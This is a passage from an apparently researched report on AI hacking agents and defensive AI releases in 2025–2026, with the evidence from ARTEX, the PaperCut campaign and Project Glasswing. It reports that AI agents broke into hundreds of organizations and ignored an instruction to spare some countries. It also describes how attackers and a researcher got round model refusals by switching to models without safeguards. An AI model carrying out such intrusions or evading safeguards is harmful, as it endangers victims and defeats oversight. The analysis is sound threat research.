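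Published code seems to speed up attacks when it removes the last obstacle. That year, attackers exploited a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin soon after somebody published an exploit, because the exploit was simple to use and easy to automate. A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software also had public exploits and got immediate attention, but attacks took much longer to begin. According to Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's analysis, an attacker had to corrupt the device's memory reliably, get around several built-in protections and deal with a custom encryption scheme. BlueKeep fits this pattern, since Metasploit's module still needed a skilled operator.

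AI models are a more recent possible cause, but the dates fit them poorly too. The largest drop, from 32 days to 5, had already happened by 2023. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant didn't consider even 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, though attackers were using it to speed up parts of their work. VulnCheck found that 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help were on its list of exploited vulnerabilities. That is 1.3%, about the rate for flaws in general. VulnCheck's data end in June 2026, and models have since become considerably better at attacking networks. An attack that began in the autumn may not appear in published statistics until next year.

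Other explanations don't involve attack tools. Security companies have become better at spotting zero-days, so some of the rise since 2018 may be attacks that would once have gone unnoticed. Catalogs have also changed, and VulnCheck traces much of the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to a few companies that began issuing many CVE numbers for WordPress plugins.

Tools may have a clearer effect on patching, but one that works against defenders. The number of new CVEs rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of flaws newly recognized as exploited rose by 10%. If AI-assisted searching accounts for much of the increase in CVEs, researchers are finding flaws faster than organizations can install the repairs, and a tool that defenders adopted first may lengthen their patch lag. The 2026 increase can't explain the rise in patch time from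 32 to 43 days that Verizon reported, since that rise ended in October 2025.

Testing any of these explanations would require comparing two groups of similar flaws over the same months, those that a new tool makes easier to exploit and those that it doesn't. Mandiant's and Verizon's figures combine the two groups.

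## AI hacking agents anyone can run, 2025 and 2026

Metasploit, Mimikatz and ZMap run the commands a person gives them. The person then has to read the result and decide what to try next, which takes skill. In an AI hacking agent, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reads the results and makes those decisions. A program around the model, called a framework or harness, runs the scanner or exploit the model selects and returns the output to it. The user only has to state a goal in ordinary words.

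Most of the scanners and exploits these agents use are ones people already ran by hand. The model usually comes separately, so a user can connect the same framework to Claude or GPT, which may refuse to attack someone, or to a cheaper model that won't refuse.

### HexStrike-AI: boasts first, evidence later

HexStrike-AI is a free framework intended for defenders. On 3 September 2025, Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reported that criminals had begun discussing attacks with it within hours of its release. They were interested in three flaws that Citrix had disclosed the week before in NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to companies' servers. If they attacked that quickly, this would be the fastest adoption by attackers of any tool in these cases.

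The evidence for it consists of posts on criminal forums. According to The Hacker News (2025), the posters claimed to have exploited all three flaws and offered others access to lists of servers that looked vulnerable. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* calls them "alleged threat actors" and says a Check Point employee had published screenshots of their posts. The widely repeated claim that an attack takes under ten minutes also comes from the posters. People who sell stolen access have a reason to exaggerate, and so does Check Point, which sells protection against them.

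Better evidence came eight months later, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a group, probably linked to China, that had used HexStrike-AI and a similar framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google did not give the date of the attacks or their outcome. The first hostile use of HexStrike-AI therefore came either within hours of its release, if the forum posts are true, or sometime in the next eight months.

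### ARTEX: 74 days in public

The dates for ARTEX, a Chinese framework, are much firmer.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July | The developer publishes ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| August | Earliest hostile use known to the FBI |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws it |
| 30 October | Google publishes advice for defenders |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert |

The release date comes from the scanning company Censys, as reported in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) also puts the release in July and dates hostile use to "at least August". Attackers therefore began using ARTEX at most 36 days after its release. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its advice in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), 96 days after the release. Some security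 companies must have known about the attacks sooner, because reports of abuse had already led the developer to withdraw the tool.

Google's title refers to other frameworks of the same kind. One of them, Cairn, is also Chinese, and ARTEX's documentation cites it as a design model. Cairn is therefore probably older than ARTEX, but that doesn't show when attackers first used it.

Unlike the HexStrike claims, the ARTEX cases have identifiable victims. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also broke into a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, and at least tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The FBI's alert says they gained access to those accounts, but its text as reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) says only that they *attempted* to sign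 in, as does YAC News, which traces the figure to Microsoft. The number of accounts actually breached is unknown.

Some of the intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. ARTEX generates a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes it easy to detect in principle. But many organizations take days to notice an intruder, and an alarm helps only organizations that can respond within an hour or two.

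In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) counted 1,465 machines on the internet with a visible ARTEX control panel. The FBI's figure for early November is more than 1,600. As with Cobalt Strike's servers, the count can't separate testers from criminals. It also overrepresents careless users, since the control panel doesn't need to be open to the whole internet.

Some of those users were running a copy with a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the machine. According to YAC News, somebody had put this ready-to-run copy on a public software registry, where people downloaded it about 9,000 times. In early November, 62 of the visible installations were running it. Nobody has publicly reported an attack through the backdoor.

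**Effect of withdrawing ARTEX.** The developer said ARTEX was for learning and authorized testing and would become closed source. By then, other people had published their own versions, including one that promised continued maintenance and an English translation. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of copies, and somebody was selling a commercial edition. In terms of Commey's model, attackers who missed the original could find a substitute almost immediately, so withdrawing it after 74 days could have delayed very few of them.

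Withdrawing ARTEX also did not affect the models behind it. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards against this kind of work. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an operation, studied by Amazon, in which attackers stole access keys for AI models and used them to carry out more thefts.

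### Would attackers have built their own?

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks. That may be true, but more capable groups were building similar systems without it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a group that broke into an organization's cloud systems and built its own agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. In another campaign, Unit 42 found an attacker running a DeepSeek model through a customized version of Hermes Agent, an open-source framework.

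In two other cases, it is unclear whether the attackers relied on a framework anyone could download. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026, the month ARTEX was released. Agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers exploit_agent, a system Google described in November. If both descriptions are right, which attack was first depends on how much human direction still counts as full automation.

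The effect of publishing a framework therefore probably depends on who uses it. A group that could build its own saves perhaps a few days of work, while an amateur gets something they couldn't have built. Nobody has counted how many of ARTEX's users were amateurs.

### The PaperCut campaign

The most closely documented attack of this kind used a coding tool instead of a published hacking framework. On 27 August 2026 the maker of PaperCut, printer-management software popular with schools and libraries, published an advisory on two flaws. GreyNoise, the company whose database helped to classify the Log4Shell scanners, had been tracking an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, at one internet address since early July. Four days after the advisory, that attacker began targeting PaperCut.

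| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up an empty workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organization in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Administrator rights over that organization's whole network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins and reaches 11 organizations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers compromised |
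| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker first broke in just under four hours after starting work and eventually compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the servers, a share GreyNoise attributes mainly to PaperCut's customer base.

The attacker ran hundreds of agents on Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but connected it to a DeepSeek model, so the safeguards in OpenAI's own models didn't apply. DeepSeek is known for open-weight models, but GreyNoise doesn't specify which model the attacker used or whether they ran it on their own machines. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a Chinese model was capable enough to carry it out, but weaker evidence about what downloadable weights made possible.

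The attacker's collection of public security tools included Mimikatz, 15 years after its release, though GreyNoise didn't see every tool in use.

The agents stopped early on to ask the attacker for permission to continue, and they did not always follow instructions. The attacker told them to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise counted 20 compromised servers in eight of those countries.

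After breaking in, the attacker collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organizations. GreyNoise says the attacker didn't immediately follow up on every break-in, so the count of 12 doesn't show how often the agents would have succeeded if they had tried everywhere. In at least one case, Cloudflare's firewall stopped them.

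This evidence is much stronger than the forum posts about HexStrike-AI. GreyNoise had timed records of the attacker's activity and worked with other companies to notify victims. A second company, Blackpoint Cyber, recovered project files from what appears to be the same campaign. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reports that AI helped manage the campaign as well as write the code, and that the earliest files looked more like vulnerability research than an attack.

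### What a human team could have done

People could have matched the speed and scale of the first stage. Groups linked to China exploited React2Shell within hours of the patch, and WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers without AI.

Writing the exploit in four hours may also have mattered less than it seems. With the 30-day half-life used earlier, about 89% of vulnerable PaperCut servers would still have been open when the mass campaign began, five days after the advisory. If a human team had needed four more days to write the exploit, 81% would have been open, and the same campaign would have compromised about 400 servers instead of 440. A four-week delay would have cut the number to about 230. Agents make a large difference only if the alternative is a very slow attack or none.

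The work after a break-in usually differs between networks, so a fixed script is less useful and agents should have a bigger advantage. But the attacker's longest route to network-wide administrator rights took 144 minutes. At that pace, one person could have taken over all 12 networks in about 29 hours. Even if people worked at a fifth of that speed, a team of five could have done it in a working week.

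A small, competent team could therefore have achieved what the attacker did, but with the agents, the attacker didn't need one. Arete reached a similar conclusion about another campaign, against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls, in which commercial AI tools let an attacker operate at a scale that would normally take a larger group but didn't replace technical skill. If the PaperCut attacker had followed up everywhere, the agents might also have taken over hundreds of networks at once, which a small team could not have done.

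### A rumor is enough

Open-source maintainers usually try to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it, discussing a repair among themselves for a few days and releasing it within a week or two. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that this approach no longer works. About ten minutes after a security patch was up for discussion, his website began to receive probes for that type of flaw (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*).

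Madhavapeddy then tried it himself. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his agents found the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", so he could have exploited it well before the public patch. Claude Fable refused the task, and he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The ten-minute probes are weaker evidence than the agents' success, because their timing could be a coincidence. Automated scanners constantly try common types of flaw, including this one, on every website they can reach. But the agents' success is only one trial, by someone who knew the code well and knew there was something to find. A proper test would give agents hints about many programs, some with the flaw and some without, and compare their results with those of agents that got no hint.

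Still, the finding fits earlier cases. Attackers have long studied patches to learn how to exploit the flaws being fixed, and they may have done the same with the proposed fix for Log4Shell before its patch came out. If Madhavapeddy is right, an agent can work from a single sentence about the flaw.

Advance warning is riskier now that AI hacking agents can help outsiders use vague hints that were once nearly worthless to them. Briefing firewall and hosting companies early protected some customers against React2Shell, but each additional recipient might let slip a hint. Maintainers can respond by warning fewer people, which gives up some of that protection, or by shortening the time between the warning and the release.

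According to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing continuously, and having hosting networks filter out attacks until users have updated. Developing fixes in private is hard for projects that do all their work in public. Releasing continuously helps only if users install updates just as often, and judging by the repair curves, most organizations don't.

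Maintainers are also receiving more security reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. He estimates that about three-quarters contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number in two or three days and now takes three or four weeks, so he has to release fixes without one. Organizations that rely on CVE numbers may not notice a fix until its number arrives, while attackers can learn of the flaw earlier by reading the code.

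### What defenders have run

Security teams use tools like ARTEX to probe their own defenses, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). As with Metasploit, outsiders can't count how often they do this, and almost all the public evidence on ARTEX is about attacks.

The closest defensive counterparts to ARTEX came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software with no human help. In the final round in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organizers, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. The teams then published their systems for anyone to use.

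The published systems weren't easy to run because the teams had built them around the contest's own cloud infrastructure. Team Atlanta, which won, later adapted its system to run elsewhere and reported ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects covered by OSS-Fuzz. That is a respectable result for projects that had already been through years of fuzzing, but tiny beside OSS-Fuzz's total of 50,000. Because Team Atlanta was using its own system, the result is also little evidence of whether anyone else has adopted it. As with fuzzers, people can run the system without leaving traces that an outside scan could count.

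The best-documented defensive results come from systems that companies keep private. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* credits AISLE's system with finding 12 flaws in OpenSSL, the software that once contained Heartbleed. (Here "zero-day" means previously unknown, not necessarily attacked.) AISLE and Google's Big Sleep, another AI system that searches for flaws, have also found dozens of serious flaws in widely used software such as Linux and cURL. Another Google system, CodeMender, repairs flaws automatically. Like OSS-Fuzz, these systems protect people who will never run them, provided that maintainers accept the repairs and users install them.

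Criminals have also begun using AI to find software flaws. Google's May 2026 report describes a group that planned mass attacks through a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool. The flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step. An ordinary fuzzer would probably have missed it. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, partly because the attack code contained an invented severity score. Google told the tool's maker and believes it may have stopped the attacks before they began.

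There is less evidence on whether models can help with parts of defense other than finding flaws, such as recognizing an attack in progress. According to GreyNoise, most public tests of AI in security measure attacking skills. The company has started its own index, which tests 46 closed and open-weight models on writing rules that detect malicious traffic and files, and on reconstructing what an attacker did.

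## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given to some defenders first

Anyone could download ARTEX from the day its developer published it. Anthropic instead restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that proved unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Project Glasswing, which allowed only selected organizations to use the model, for defensive work.

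Anthropic expected other models to catch up soon, writing in its launch statement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely. On the project's page, it promised defenders a head start.

The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself; Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but didn't name them. IBM joined in May. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, again without naming them.

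Firms based in China or Russia, or with majority owners there, could not join because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers didn't get the model either. Many of them make money from bug bounties, which are payments for each valid report of a flaw in a company's software.

### What the firms with access disclosed

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used the launch as a natural experiment. He collected all 176,384 CVEs from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in a Chinese national database, and matched each to the firms whose products it affects. He compared the firms with access, which are the twelve launch partners and IBM, mainly with 267 Chinese firms that could never have joined.

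His method compares rates of growth. If a Chinese firm goes from 10 disclosures a month to 12 while a firm with access goes from 100 to 240, the first has grown by a factor of 1.2 and the second by 2.4, so the method credits access with a doubling. In Mosk's notation, firm $i$ publishes $N_{it}$ vulnerabilities in month $t$, and

$$\log(1 + N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta \cdot \text{Access}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

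Here $\alpha_i$ is the firm's usual level, $\delta_t$ is whatever affected all firms that month, and $\beta$ is the extra growth that came with access. The estimate for $\beta$ is 0.784. Since $e^{0.784}$ is about 2.2, disclosures at the firms with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 vulnerabilities per firm per month.

The raw average rose more, from 29 a month per firm to 116, largely because of two companies. Google went from an average of 70 a month before the launch to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft went from 100 to 592. The Linux Foundation hardly changed. The logarithm gives each firm equal weight, so 2.2 is closer to what happened at a typical partner.

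Mosk varied the comparison in several ways:

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, October 2025 to September 2026 | +120% |
| The same, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with a pretend launch one year earlier | −3% |

The pretend launch had no effect, as it should if the method works. The 40% looks much weaker because it covers only the first two months. It stops there because some of the non-Chinese firms may have gained access in June. Measured against the Chinese firms, the increases in those two months were 27% and 68%, so the two comparisons roughly agree.

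The second row of the table is a bigger problem for the study. Chinese firms had also lost access to Anthropic's ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which other companies could use from February 2026. When Mosk estimates a separate effect for Opus 4.6, the effect he can attribute to Mythos Preview roughly halves. The split is imprecise because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, which the calculation assigns to Opus. Still, some of the doubling probably came from AI that most of the world could buy.

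The credits in the CVE records are another reason for caution. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose eightfold, from about 4 a month per firm to 32, and this is the best evidence that the model was responsible. But that rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders, who didn't have the model, tripled. Most of that growth came from people with no credited finds in 2024, and public AI tools may have helped many of them get started.

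High-impact vulnerabilities rose by a factor of two and a half, and flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without a password doubled. Flaws such as missing permission checks rose about as much as memory errors, which are easy for a machine to confirm because they crash the program.

The firms also don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. A company reserves a CVE number when it accepts or confirms a flaw, and the median wait from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. The number of flaws that had waited more than three months didn't change.

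### Whether fixing kept up

Mosk found no sign that the extra discoveries slowed repairs. He looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, had sent to firms with and without access. Firms with access fixed them at least as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for their users, still shipped fixes for the partners' flaws in a median of one day.

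Both tests leave out flaws still waiting for a fix, which would show a repair bottleneck most clearly, because the Zero Day Initiative publishes an advisory only once the maker has shipped a fix. Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month, most of them still undisclosed. By comparison, the 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month. Mosk concedes that repair capacity may already be limiting disclosures.

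He also observes only when software makers release fixes, not when anyone installs them. The 470 extra disclosures a month give the people who run the software more patches to install.

### Why the exploited share fell

The share of the firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two-thirds of the pre-launch share of 1.4%. It fell even though attackers could read every advisory the firms published and earlier studies had found that attacks often increase after disclosure.

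A share can fall because attackers exploit fewer flaws or because there are more flaws to divide by. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws, attackers exploit 14 of them, and then the firms disclose more while attackers do exactly what they did before:

| Flaws disclosed | Exploited within a month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 2,200 | 14 | 0.6% |
| 4,000 | 14 | 0.35% |

The second row uses Mosk's estimate of growth at a typical firm, and the third uses the growth in the raw total. His result corresponds to a share of about 0.5%, which lies between the two. The extra disclosures could therefore produce the whole fall even if they prevented no attacks.

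In the body of the paper, Mosk counts exploited vulnerabilities separately, using the 26 non-Chinese firms as the comparison because attacks on Chinese products come to light much later. The firms with access disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. He concludes that the lower share exploited "reflects dilution" and calls the decline suggestive.

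The count is too imprecise to show whether exploitation rose or fell. Its standard errors allow for anything from a 68% fall to a 38% rise in the number of flaws exploited within three months. Mosk writes that the data rule out a doubling of attacks. That is true for the three-month window but not for the first month after publication, when the range is from a 54% fall to a 164% rise.

The share of zero-days also fell, by about 70%, but dilution affects this figure even more directly. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, while a flaw that a model finds by reading code is almost by definition one that nobody has noticed in an attack. Adding thousands of these flaws lowers the zero-day share whatever attackers do. If the partners were finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days should fall too, and so far it hasn't. Mosk points out that this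 effect would take time to appear, because most of the zero-days used between April and September had probably been prepared before the launch. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

His abstract makes a stronger claim than this analysis, concluding that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". That is literally true, but most flaws are never attacked, so it is weak evidence of how many attacks the fixes prevented.

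Recorded attacks did not rise with the project's advisories, despite fears that these would give attackers many new targets. Public exploit code for the firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds, roughly in step with disclosures, and the new flaws scored as high as earlier ones on a widely used system for predicting exploitation. Mosk attributes the result to attackers' limited capacity, which leads them to choose the most profitable flaws. AI agents that write exploits cheaply could loosen that limit.

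Anthropic picked large American companies with big security teams, which might have pulled ahead of the Chinese firms even without the model. The two groups' disclosures had not been diverging before the launch, which is some evidence against this, but the groups are very different. Five makers, mostly of routers, account for about two-thirds of the Chinese vulnerabilities. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. Mosk found no change in Chinese disclosure around the launch. He did find that VulDB, an independent organization that issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued far fewer from May to July, which would make the firms with access look somewhat better in those months.

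### How long the head start lasted

The value of a restricted release depends on how soon everyone else gets a similar model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures this by matching a new open-weight model to an older closed model that performs similarly and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

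The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a web application or breaking weak encryption, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from June did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may have been slightly closer to the closed models than the tests suggest. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of the research organization Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

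These lags show how quickly open-weight models caught up with ordinary progress. Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its figures didn't predict when open-weight models would match it. The next test, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), seemed to justify the warning. Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% in this joint British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

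Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap. It came out in October, and Moonshot released its weights in November. On three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic had given to vetted partners in June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026), but the model evidently kept much of its hacking ability.

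Since Mythos 5 was an improvement on Mythos Preview, the launch partners' lead over people using open-weight models lasted about seven months at most, plus the few weeks of early access before the announcement:

| Date (2026) | Event | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch partners have Mythos Preview | – |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 days |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations join | 8 weeks |
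| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 becomes public, with restrictions on hacking | 21 weeks |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights become public | About 7 months |

The organizations that joined in June had a lead of about five months. These figures come from tests of breaking into networks, but the partners mostly used Mythos Preview to find flaws in code. An open-weight model could match it at breaking into networks and still lag at finding flaws.

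Companies outside Glasswing had a fairly strong substitute for Mythos Preview within weeks, though one that might refuse some legitimate work. GPT-5.5, a closed model, came out 16 days after the Glasswing announcement, and AISI described it as a jump comparable to Mythos Preview. In one academic test with 898 real vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. On a US government test of the same skill, they scored 57.2 and 40.7. OpenAI restricted risky uses in the public version and offered a freer one to vetted security professionals, so a criminal couldn't simply have used the public version in place of Mythos Preview. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, says Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 in the same way, as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards.

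Leading models have kept improving. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards switched off had broken into a much harder test network in every completed run. Defenders with early access to each new model can renew their lead, but each time they have to race to install patches before the next open-weight model arrives.

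Seven months is a short time for that. If organizations still patch Microsoft products as slowly as they did in Kenna Security's data, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in July would still have been open on more than a quarter of affected machines when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

### Flaws found but not fixed

Anthropic also ran its models on open-source software itself and publishes a running count of the results. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures in a message to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones:

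| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Many of the November reports were recent, so the 12% makes maintainers look slower than they are. But even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some will never be patched, because maintainers decided they weren't worth fixing or somebody had already reported them. Others may have patches that Anthropic doesn't know about. Even so, this is much slower than with OSS-Fuzz, where developers typically fixed a bug within days.

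By November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, far more than these reports cover. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, counted before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step, and says it has confirmed many bugs that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. It has sent another 3,225 findings straight to maintainers without the independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them.

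The sharpest criticism comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which lists 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and calls that total a staggering failure.

That number is almost certainly too low. It comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, where the "fixed" label covers fewer cases than the dashboard's count of patches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 flaws fixed and the dashboard showed 421 patched. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws over the next two months. VulnCheck's list of 442 CVEs also suggests that more than 217 flaws have been fixed, since software makers usually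 publish a CVE together with a fix.

The 0.5% is misleading as a measure of the whole project. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German news site KIberblick, checks VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and notes that the dashboard leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. Mosk's study tries to measure these flaws, which probably outnumber the ones on the dashboard.

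VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But about 1% of all CVEs are exploited within a few months, so we would expect four or five, and a difference that small could easily be chance. A successful defensive program would also produce a low number, so the count doesn't show whether the program worked or the danger was exaggerated.

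Other objections are stronger. Anthropic acknowledges that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it measures whether a bug is real, not whether the report was useful. By November, the ledger listed 1,654 findings as duplicates. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but in June VulnCheck found that some patches had come out before Anthropic's reports, including one for an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had already found and fixed. As with fuzzers, this overlap suggests that attackers could find the same flaws, which makes it more dangerous to wait months before reporting them.

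In October, Anthropic began offering OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up and sends them the reports directly. Maintainers check the reports themselves, which avoids the shortage of reviewers, with very different results. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet judged the other nine.

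The maintainer of radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, had a better experience. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports in one email and finding no false positives, even though he had used fuzzers for years and had fixed everything an OpenAI service found earlier in 2026. But he runs the project alone as a hobby, and to meet its policy of fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, he would have had to fix one about every four minutes.

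Firefox had far more people for the job. Version 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found, and pancake estimates that the work took roughly two months and involved more than 100 developers. A well-staffed project can therefore use the model to protect its users within weeks, while a maintainer with less help can be left with a backlog for months.

### Those left out

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had found at least one vulnerability in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies outside the project. However, the decline may have started before the launch, because these researchers' work on the partners' software was already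 drifting down in 2025.

Chinese and Russian companies had to rely on other models. GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models when Mosk compared them, scored 21.4 on the US government's exploit-writing test, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Mosk compares their exclusion to an export control imposed by a private company. The exclusion also affects people in other countries, since Chinese routers and cameras are sold around the world and criminals already use them to build botnets. People in China still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw that Mythos Preview found, if they install the update.

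Even organizations with access to Mythos have lost it for a time. Anthropic's model page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists a period when Mythos 5 was unavailable to customers, followed by a notice that export controls had been lifted and that Anthropic had restored access for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. The next version, Mythos 5.1, also went only to a small set of vetted organizations. Anthropic has said it hopes to open Mythos 5 more broadly.

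## Does the record support equal benefit from open AI models?

An organization that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing can still download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, and so can a criminal. Supporters of open weights think this access leaves defenders better off. Opponents think attackers gain more. Others mainly want defenders to get each new capability some months early.

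### The case for open weights

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that assessments of an open model should consider its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to what attackers can already do. The invented scanner example used the same comparison, since the harm from the public scanner depended on whether the gang already had a private one.

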